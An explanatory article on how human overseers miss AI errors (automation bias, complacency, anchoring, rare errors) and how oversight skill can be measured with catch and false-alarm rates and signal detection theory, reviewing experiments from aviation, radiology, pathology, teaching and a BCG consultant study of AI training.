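# Training Human Overseers to Catch AI Errors

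## What an overseer does, and how the skill differs from using AI well

An overseer is a person who checks what an AI system produces or does and can correct or stop it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. People also oversee AI when no law requires it, such as when they read an AI's draft before sending it out.

People can train for work with AI in two ways. Productivity training is meant to help them get more or better work out of it, for example by writing clear instructions and choosing which tasks to hand over. Oversight training is meant to raise the share of the AI's errors that they notice and correct. The two skills have a common basis but depend on different habits, so someone who is good at working with AI may not be good at catching its mistakes. Overall accuracy, a common way of scoring people who work with AI, barely distinguishes one skill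 from the other.

### A reviewer at work

In an invented but ordinary case, a coding assistant writes a function for an online shop that splits a bill into equal monthly instalments. It also writes tests for the function, and they pass. A programmer then has to decide whether to add the code to the shop's software.

Reading the tests, she notices that every amount in them divides evenly: 90 euros over three months, 120 over four. The function could therefore mishandle uneven amounts without failing any test. She needs evidence that doesn't come from the assistant, because a system that wrote a faulty function may well give a confident "yes" when asked whether it handles uneven amounts. She runs the function on 100 euros over three months and gets three instalments of 33.33, which add up to 99.99. She then has to judge whether the missing cent matters. It does, because the shop's specification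 requires the instalments to add up to the bill. Finally, she has to send the code back, even though the tests pass, a fluent summary describes the function as complete, and a colleague is waiting to release it.

An overseer has to suspect an error, find independent evidence, judge whether the AI is wrong, and, if it is, act against its advice. Skill at one step does little to make up for failure at another. For example, a programmer who would immediately recognise a missing cent as a bug won't see it if she is satisfied with test amounts that don't produce it.

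*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. Its running example is a radiologist who spots a wrong AI reading of a head scan, judges it a danger to the patient, overrides it and changes the report. In this account, monitoring works only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening requires authority, expertise and willingness, and the intervention must be feasible at that moment. Several of these conditions are outside the overseer's control, so training alone can't meet them. For example, a course can't give a reviewer the authority to block a release.

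### What a productive user does

Overseer is a role, as Gaube and colleagues stress, and one person can be both user and overseer of the same system. The programmer who rejected the instalment code may have asked for it an hour earlier. To continue the illustration, she used the assistant productively by describing the function precisely, handing over the parts it usually does well and keeping the rest for herself. She worked on something else while it ran. As a user, she accepts code that comes back with its tests passing, and this is usually the right decision.

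Users and overseers both need to know what the AI is good at, users to decide what to delegate and overseers to decide where to look for errors. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a review that draws on older research into automation, argues that people must understand a system's capabilities and limits to rely on it appropriately, and that trusting it more is no substitute for that understanding.

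But an overseer needs to know which outputs to doubt, not just how often the AI fails. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students classify invented tissue samples with the help of a simulated AI. Its advice was wrong on one sample in six, always on samples with the same mix of dark and light cells. Only some students had heard beforehand how accurate the AI was. When asked afterwards to estimate its error rate, the uninformed students came closest, with an average of 22.3%, but they also made the most errors on the samples where the advice was wrong.

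The two roles conflict over how much time and effort to spend on checking. Suppose the AI is right 19 times out of 20. Then 19 checks out of 20 find nothing, and someone who skipped them would have finished sooner with the same result. Checking helps only with the remaining output, and the benefit is often that something doesn't happen, such as a customer complaining about a cent. Employers can make this worse. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly instead of engaging with it critically. To some extent, then, practice at using AI productively is practice at accepting its output. An experiment with management consultants has tested whether this makes people worse at catching errors.

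### Names for the failures

Researchers on automation have terms for these failures, many of them from aviation. *Complacency* is checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants. *Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants. A complacent programmer never runs the function on 100 euros. A programmer with automation bias runs it, sees 99.99, and concludes she must have misread the specification, since the tests pass. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, notes that researchers had typically treated the two separately. They can be hard to tell apart from the outside, because both end with somebody accepting an error.

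The errors come in two forms. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, and a *commission error* is following machine advice that is wrong. Skitka measured both in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates completed simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and recommended the wrong response to another 6. The students knew that it could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

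Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students who had never had an aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on their screens. People can follow a machine's instructions in a particular case even when they distrust it in general. These students estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%.

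When people are free to accept or reject an AI's advice, the usual terms for their errors are over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Someone who avoids both has *calibrated reliance*, which much of the literature calls "appropriate reliance". Reliance has to be calibrated case by case, not just on average. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person accepts 80% of its advice at random, their trust matches its reliability, but they also accept 80% of its wrong advice. Measures such as the "switch fraction", the share of cases in which people drop their own answer for the AI's, therefore can't show whether reliance is calibrated. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025)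 treats such measures as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and treats whether they rely on it appropriately as a harder question.

### Counting what an overseer catches

The remedy is to score people separately on the cases where the AI was wrong and the cases where it was right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, use the two quantities that matter most here:

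$$P(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI wrong}) \qquad P(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI right})$$

When the overseer only accepts or rejects, the left-hand quantity is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer recognises as wrong. The right-hand one is the share of correct outputs that the overseer lets through, and whatever it lacks of 100% is the *false alarm rate*. (When people have to give an answer of their own, the left-hand quantity is a little stricter than a catch rate, since somebody can see that the AI is wrong and still not find the right answer.)

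Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything is right about the 950 good outputs, which gives 95% accuracy and a catch rate of zero. Another reviewer catches 30 of the 50 errors but wrongly rejects 40 good outputs. That makes 30 + 910 = 940 correct decisions, or 94% accuracy. The reviewer who accepts everything therefore has the higher overall accuracy, despite catching no errors.

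The reason is plain once overall accuracy is written out as a weighted average:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.95 \times P(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI right}) + 0.05 \times P(\text{human right} \mid \text{AI wrong})$$

The catch rate has a weight of 0.05 in the score. Going from catching no errors to catching all of them adds at most five points, and a false alarm rate of a little over 5% cancels that gain. The problem gets worse as AI improves. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the weight falls to 0.01 and the score barely measures oversight.

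Real people can also score better overall with an aid while doing worse on the cases where it fails. Skitka's students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.7 without it, but the higher total hid their extra misses on the events where the aid was silent. Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans. In one condition, a language model split each task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The overall accuracy of three-person panels rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions the model got wrong when it answered alone fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop.

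The catch rate alone can also mislead. A reviewer who rejects everything catches all 50 errors. One who rejects three in five outputs at random catches about 30, as many as the careful reviewer, but also rejects 570 good outputs.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for people who have to pick out a faint signal from noise, handles both rates together. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to the overseer's job. Every output gives the reviewer some impression that something is off, from very faint to very strong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap because some good code looks odd and some bad code looks clean. The reviewer sets a threshold on this scale and rejects whatever falls above it.

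*Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations. It expresses how different good and bad outputs look to this reviewer. The *criterion*, written $c$, is where the line sits, and so how ready the reviewer is to object. In the standard version of the theory both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Let $H$ be the catch rate, $F$ the false alarm rate, and $z$ the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

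$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A $d'$ of zero means that the reviewer can't tell good from bad at all. A lower $c$ means a readier objector. (The sign depends on the convention: in some papers a negative $c$ stands for readiness to accept the AI's advice.)

The reviewer who catches 30 errors and rejects 40 good outputs has a $d'$ of about 2, which is fairly good. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports an experiment in which an automated aid recommended manoeuvres to the left or right. People followed its advice on 75.3% of the trials where it was correct and on 56.6% of those where it was wrong. Those averages give a $d'$ of roughly 0.5, which means people noticed some of the aid's errors but had difficulty telling good advice from bad.

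Suppose the careful reviewer takes a course that only warns that AI makes mistakes. The warning doesn't change how a missing cent or odd-but-correct code looks to the reviewer. It lowers the reviewer's threshold for objecting without making errors easier to distinguish from correct work. A different course might teach the reviewer where this AI tends to go wrong and how to test for it, which would make errors easier to distinguish. The table shows how each course could affect the same reviewer.

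| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Good outputs rejected (of 950) | $d'$ | $c$ | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 30 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 94% |
| More suspicious, no better at telling | 42 | 153 | 2.0 | 0 | 84% |
| Better at telling, no more false alarms | 42 | 40 | 2.7 | 0.4 | 95% |

Both courses raise the catch rate from 60% to 84%, so they look equally good if the final exam contains only wrong outputs. They differ on the good outputs, where the suspicious reviewer raises more than nine extra false alarms for each extra error caught. Nearly four in five of that reviewer's objections are now unfounded.

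The suspicious reviewer is still the better one to have if letting an error through does more than about ten times as much harm as rejecting a good output. The best criterion also depends on whether the person or the AI is more accurate. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral criterion works best when they are about equally accurate, and a leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate. But an employer can try to change a reviewer's criterion with a memo, so training is worth its cost only if it raises $d'$.

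There is decent evidence that well-meant training often makes people more suspicious without making them more skilled. The best-studied case is *Bad News*, a free browser game in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe how two of them re-analysed the data with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, the game had made players more sceptical of headlines in general, including true ones, and no better at telling true from false. One exception had used true headlines so familiar that players rated them near the top of the scale before playing. In the other, which used Indian headlines, those shown after the game may have been easier to judge than those shown before it. When Seabrooke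 and colleagues repeated that study with 150 Indian participants and rotated the headlines between the two tests, both the improvement and the extra scepticism disappeared. A few other experiments with the game show small gains in telling true from false.

The pattern looks similar with language models. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) gave 400 people logic and estimation questions along with a model's advice, and tested three ways of curbing over-reliance, including a disclaimer. The interventions reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. The criterion can also shift toward accepting more answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), showing people the model's reasoning trace made them call its answers correct more often, whether the answers were right or wrong.

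AI overseers can have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation came with an account of supposed checking steps, which varied in detail. The models caught nearly every planted error at every level of detail, since they could always see the evidence. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the most susceptible model's rate of rejecting correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%.

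The tissue-sample experiment seems at first to contradict this. Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. On the samples where the AI erred, these students made errors 13% of the time, against 29% for students who heard nothing about its accuracy, though the difference was statistically clear only in the second half of the assisted trials. The groups hardly differed on the other samples. By the measures above, a one-sentence warning alone increased sensitivity.

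The likely explanation is that the task was easy. The students classified samples as positive or negative by whether dark cells outnumbered light ones. They had passed a practice round, and the sample was on the screen next to the advice, so a student who doubted the advice could check it by looking. A warning can raise sensitivity in this way when it prompts people to check evidence they already know how to read. A programmer who can run the function on 100 euros has such evidence, unlike one who can only reread the assistant's summary. Even on the easy task, warnings only partly corrected the problem. In a later experiment in the series, people who got both the AI's advice and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

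## Why people miss AI errors

The students who classified tissue samples sometimes followed wrong advice that they could have checked by looking, so a lack of evidence or skill can't fully explain why people miss AI errors. Researchers have proposed several other causes. The person may be paying attention to another task, or checking may not seem worth the effort. Seeing the AI's answer may shift the person's own judgement towards it. People have little reason to check a system that has been right for weeks, and rare errors are easy to miss even for someone who is looking for them. These causes often occur together, but it matters which one is at work, because a course on recognising faulty code won't help a programmer who has no time to read the code.

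### Attention on something else

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential account by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, traces both failures to attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one. Skitka's students were in this position because the aid also monitored the gauges, while they alone tracked the moving target. Favouring the target was reasonable, and it did no harm as long as the aid announced every event.

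Automation bias seems harder to explain this way, because people can follow wrong advice with the contrary evidence in front of them. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute this to failures of attention. People may not look at the evidence, or they may look without taking in enough to see that it contradicts the machine. For example, a programmer who does run the instalment function on 100 euros may glance at three equal instalments and not notice the missing cent.

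Each time someone skips a check without bad consequences, they check a little less the next time. Noticing an error can break this habit, but someone who has stopped checking is unlikely to notice one. How much checking declines depends on the person, the workload and the reliability of the system. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

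The account fits busy cockpits best. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) points out that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, so the difficulty of verifying an output may also be a cause. The account is also hard to test by counting errors, because a missed error fits it whether or not the person looked at the evidence. A proper test needs a record of what people looked at and for how long.

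### The effort of checking

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how a little extra work affects people's willingness to object. The researchers showed 2,784 people in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, though the researchers had chosen the values themselves so that they could plant errors. Participants had to say whether each value was correct. Some only had to mark a wrong value as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one.

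Participants who had to type in the right value objected less often. They accepted more wrong values but rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The gap in accuracy disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. This looks like a change in criterion with little change in sensitivity. People seem to want stronger grounds for objecting when it takes more work. Beck and colleagues emphasise the missed errors and suggest that one group could judge the values while another corrects them. Whether the extra work does harm overall depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

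Half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would get a £0.75 bonus on top of the £1.95 fee, but they did not do meaningfully better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too unlikely, or participants may already have been trying and found the hard tables too difficult. They spent about as long on wrong values as on correct ones (54 seconds against 55), so the errors don't seem to have made them look more closely.

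### An answer already on the screen

People who see a number before making an estimate tend to guess closer to it than they otherwise would. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. It differs from accepting an AI's answer, since someone can reject the answer and still shift their own estimate towards it.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the pull on 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A common model treats the final judgement $F$ as a weighted average of the person's initial estimate $I$ and the advice $A$:

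$$F = (1-w)\,I + w\,A$$

The person ignores the advice when $w = 0$ and adopts it when $w = 1$. When Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two weights separately, they got 0.55 for the expert's own estimate and 0.44 for the AI's.

A compromise of this kind can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and the AI estimates 40%. If the pathologist settles on 30%, they would wrongly pass the sample for a DNA sequencing method that needs at least 25% tumour cells, even though they never accepted the AI's figure.

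Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate is reasonable if the advice is about as good as one's own judgement and independent of it, because averaging the two cancels out some of the errors. The experts' estimates did get closer to the truth with the AI's help, but poor advice also influenced them, though less strongly. The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images, and it raised the weight they gave the AI's estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. The attention account would predict this increase, because people with less time to examine the image have less of their own evidence to weigh against the AI's estimate.

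People can be much more inclined to follow an AI when a choice has no single right answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen job applicants alongside a simulated AI that favoured candidates of certain races. People showed little bias without the AI's suggestions, but when the AI was severely biased they followed it about 90% of the time, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

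A colleague's suggestion might influence people just as much as an AI's, so none of this shows that they give an AI special weight. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared the two. Each of 1,339 Greek teachers saw one piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The proposed mark was too harsh for some of the work, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for the rest, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

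When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if it was labeled as the AI's. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away from the fair mark. Teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up about 1.4 points away on average. Those who saw the AI label ended up 0.3 points (22%) further away, after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

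The teachers therefore gave marks well below the fair one even when they thought a colleague had proposed the 5, and the AI label accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. Anchoring may account for much of the rest, although some teachers may just have thought the work deserved less than an 8. No group marked the same work without a proposed mark, so the experiment doesn't show how much anchoring contributed.

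Goulas and colleagues think teachers took strictness as a sign of a competent grader. The evidence for this is weak. They asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks, and even in the harsh condition the teachers on average rated the AI as less able than a colleague.

### A good record

People might also stop checking because a system starts well. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three values either all correct or all wrong, and found no meaningful effect on how people handled the next seven. But in earlier work they cite, people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. Three values may be too few to build or destroy trust, and people who overlooked the early errors had no reason to become suspicious. The result is evidence against a strong effect of first impressions, but it provides little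 information about how months of good performance affect someone's checking.

People's existing attitudes mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong values and were less accurate overall. Sceptics also rejected more of the correct values, but four of the seven scored values were wrong, so readiness to object improved accuracy on this test. With an AI that is right 19 times out of 20, the same readiness could easily make sceptics less accurate.

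### Errors too rare to expect

Long stretches without errors also make people more likely to miss one. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. This loss of performance over time is called the *vigilance decrement*. Most experiments with AI advice are too short to show it. Beck's participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others, but practice could explain that as easily as fading attention.

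People also miss more targets when targets are rare, apart from any effect of fatigue. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Later experiments by the same group traced this *low-prevalence effect* mainly to a shift in the criterion, in which people who rarely find anything become more willing to say that nothing is there.

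Signal detection theory shows why they might. The criterion that does least harm overall is

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\text{share of outputs that are right}}{\text{share that are wrong}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a missed error}}\right)$$

A reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 who considers missed errors and false alarms equally bad will try to be right as often as possible. As AI errors become rarer, this reviewer's best policy is to let a larger share of them through.

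| Share of outputs that are wrong | Best criterion $c$ | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 1.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally good at telling right from wrong in every row. Wolfe's participants shifted their criterion far less, but in the same direction. People therefore miss some errors because they are responding sensibly to the wrong goal. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at a 5% error rate drops to about 0.3, and the same reviewer should catch 75% of the errors. People who get credit for overall accuracy, or for speed, have no reason to set their criterion that low.

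### What expertise protects against

In the best-known experiment on experts, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each time, they saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

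When the suggestion was correct, the 11 inexperienced readers chose the right category for 79.7% of the mammograms, the 11 moderately experienced readers for 81.3%, and the five very experienced readers for 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, those figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Experience helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers then chose the wrong category more often than not. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), while the inexperienced readers averaged five months of reading mammograms, as Diagnostic Imaging reported.

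The drop from about 80% to 20% reflects both the damage a wrong suggestion does and the help a correct one gives, because Dratsch and colleagues compared wrong suggestions with correct ones. An inexperienced reader working alone would probably have scored in between.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in brain scans with and without an AI's markings. On scans where the AI's marking was a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 of 30 when they saw the marking. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The last result suggests that someone who can recognise a harmless variation in a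 blood vessel has little reason to accept a false alarm, but the experiment had too few readers to show that experts are immune.

People who know the subject can check an AI's answer against evidence that doesn't come from the AI. Beck's participants caught far fewer errors when they needed this knowledge. They rejected 82% of the values with a misspelling, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They rejected 31% of the values whose error they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. Closer attention would not have helped much with these, or with one correct value that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know that companies can account for purchased electricity in two ways. Only 21% of participants judged that value correctly.

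Among the pathology experts, too, those with more years in the field relied less on the AI, as did those who were more confident when working alone. But those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. On average, the experts also felt more confident with the AI than without it. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether they have checked enough.

Expertise did not fully protect the Greek teachers from accepting wrong marks, even though they needed only to count correct answers. The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The effect was small or absent among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree and those less confident with technology. These differences are uncertain because the estimates overlap, but the results do not support the idea that people who are comfortable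 with technology are better at overseeing it. The teachers may also have seen that the mark was wrong but hesitated to overrule it, in which case more subject knowledge would not have helped.

### How large the effect is

Some estimates of how often AI errors mislead experts are much smaller than those from mammography. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often a pathology expert's estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold without AI, but moved to the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 AI-assisted judgements, or about 7%. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies with rates between 6% and 11%.

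This does not mean that the experts caught 93% of the AI's errors, because the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right and those where the expert had already been wrong alone, and neither kind could count as automation bias. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the line in 140 judgements, and the experts had got 100 of those right by themselves. The 38 correct answers they gave up would then be 38% of those 100. Such a calculation could also overstate automation bias, because estimates of tumour cells vary a good deal and some of those 38 judgements might have crossed the line on a second look without any AI.

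The experts switched to the AI's side of the line 67 times, correcting a wrong judgement in 29 cases and abandoning a right one in the other 38. Even so, the AI brought their estimates closer to the truth on average. The countdown did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, at an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it.

A meta-analysis cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. The evidence of benefit is stronger for some tasks. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in screening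 from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Such a trial shows that radiologists and AI do well together, but it does not show how often radiologists catch the AI's errors.

Laboratory experiments may understate the share of AI errors that people miss in everyday work, because the experiments contain so many errors. In the main part of the mammography experiment, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and all the marks that Goulas's teachers saw were wrong. Even studies designed to examine rarity often start from an unusual mix of cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. However, a radiologist in a clinic is responsible for a real patient and can often consult earlier scans or a colleague. These advantages could make errors easier to catch than in an experiment, if the radiologist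 has time to use them.

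## What productivity training does to error detection

Governments, AI companies and employers all offer courses about AI, an obvious remedy if people miss AI errors mainly because they know too little about the technology. The courses described below are mostly productivity training with some advice about checking, and it is unclear how this combination affects the share of errors people catch. In two randomised trials, one with management consultants and one with physicians, people who had taken a course still accepted a good deal of wrong output. The trained consultants may have done worse than colleagues who used the same AI without training.

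### How much of a course is about errors

The US Department of Labor (2026) published an AI Literacy Framework in February as voluntary guidance for people who design training for workers. The Department defines *AI literacy* as the basic skills people need to use and evaluate AI responsibly. The framework has five content areas with five examples in each. Four cover how AI works, what it is useful for, how to direct it and how to use it responsibly. The other covers evaluating outputs, which includes checking facts against trusted sources and spotting missing steps or faulty assumptions. Six of the 25 examples deal with finding errors, counting the five in this area and one elsewhere about confident but incorrect answers.

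A quarter is a respectable share, but the framework has little on how anybody would practise. The Department of Labor makes 35 suggestions for delivering a course, and one of them is an exercise with badly written prompts, so that learners can see what poor instructions lead to. None of the 35 is an exercise with faulty answers for learners to find, and none involves counting the errors they catch. (The nearest is a comparison of AI-generated work with human work.)

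Anthropic's *AI Fluency* course takes three to four hours. In the 2025 version, the lesson on judging the AI's output takes 20 minutes, roughly a tenth of that time. Learners choose a subject they know well, ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for three explanations of some part of it, and look for factual errors and gaps in the reasoning. Then they tell Claude what was wrong with the weakest explanation and work with it to write a better one.

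Using a familiar subject is a good idea because people catch more AI errors in subjects they understand. But nobody has planted errors in the three explanations, so a learner who finds nothing wrong can't tell whether Claude made no mistakes or made a plausible one, the kind overseers most need practice catching.

Anthropic updated the course in May 2026. One of its ten modules now covers evaluating output, another combines evaluation with prompting, and two cover prompting alone. Anthropic also offers a separate lesson, *Discernment toolkit*, which draws on interviews with 129 learners about how they checked Claude's work.

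Anthropic's data suggest that people can direct an AI more carefully while checking it less carefully. Its *AI Fluency Index* compares conversations in which Claude produced something finished, such as a document or an app, with conversations in which it didn't. When there was a finished product, people questioned Claude's reasoning 3.1 percentage points less often and identified missing context 5.2 points less often. But they clarified their goals 14.7 points more often and gave examples 13.4 points more often, according to Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index*. The drops in checking are small, and some may not be real, because a programmer may run the code before using it and never mention this in the chat.

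The third course was run by an employer, Boston Consulting Group (BCG), and lasted about 30 minutes. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a "tell, show, and do" crash course. Consultants heard how best to use GPT-4, saw an example, and then tried the advice on a task they had just completed without AI. The trainers also showed those who were about to work on a business problem an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and cautioned them against relying on it heavily for the kind of work they were about to do.

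### The consultants' experiment

The training was part of an experiment with 758 BCG consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026). The consultants used GPT-4 in 2023, when it was the most capable model available. The "jagged frontier" refers to the uneven limits of what AI can do. AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

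Each consultant first completed a task without AI as a baseline. They were then randomly assigned to do the main task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after the 30-minute overview. They had good reason to try hard, since their results could affect their annual bonuses and managers were told who was in the top 20%.

About half of the consultants (385) got a task that suited GPT-4, which was to come up with a shoe for a neglected market and take it through 18 steps, from first ideas to a press release. The other 373 got a case about Kleding, an invented company with separate brands for men, women and children. They had to tell its chief executive which brand to invest in for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete on its own, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The designers made the case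 hard enough that GPT-4 would get it wrong on the first attempt, even when given the interview notes.

| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and the overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe work (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Chose the right Kleding brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Time spent on the Kleding case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the Kleding recommendation (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

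GPT-4 raised the quality of consultants' shoe work by 29.9% without the overview and by 33.9% with it. On the Kleding case, consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it, and those who had also had the overview did worst.

GPT-4's first answer to the case was wrong, so the share of its users who chose the right brand roughly measures how many caught the error. A consultant could also have reached the right answer by getting GPT-4 to work through the problem more carefully, but that should have helped the consultants who had just had a lesson in prompting.

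The evidence that the overview did harm is weak. Among consultants given the overview, 75 of 125 chose the right brand, compared with 84 of 119 among those given GPT-4 alone. Another 13 right answers in the trained group would have closed the gap. The difference is significant only at the 10% level, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10 depending on what the analysis controls for. The finding also comes from a single case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, and a case with a different trap might have given a different result.

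The evidence that the overview didn't help is much better. A rough 95% confidence interval for its effect on the Kleding case runs from about 1 point better to about 22 points worse. So a large improvement is very unlikely, at least on that case, even though the overview warned about this kind of failure. The benefit on the shoe task is statistically clearer (p = 0.014), although it looked less certain when shoe-design experts marked the same work.

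The experiment has no false alarm rate, because GPT-4's initial answer was wrong for everyone who did the case. It therefore can't show whether the trained consultants became worse at recognising a bad answer or just readier to accept what GPT-4 gave them. Accepting GPT-4's work would probably have led them to the wrong brand in the case but helped them on the shoe task. There, Candelon and colleagues found that the more a consultant's final text differed from GPT-4's draft, the lower its quality tended to rank, by around 17 percentile points for every 10% of difference.

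People receiving the recommendations would have had trouble spotting the wrong ones too. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, the recommendations from those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than the recommendations from those without it. A manager who judges a recommendation by its coherence would be more likely to approve a wrong one if it was written with AI help.

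GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might well solve the Kleding case. The result is still relevant as long as people sometimes get tasks that their AI does badly and can't tell in advance which tasks those are.

### Overconfidence or haste

Candelon and colleagues raise the possibility that training made the consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. The times in the table seem to fit this explanation. The trained consultants spent almost five minutes less on the case than the untrained consultants who also used GPT-4, and this difference is statistically clearer than the difference in correct answers.

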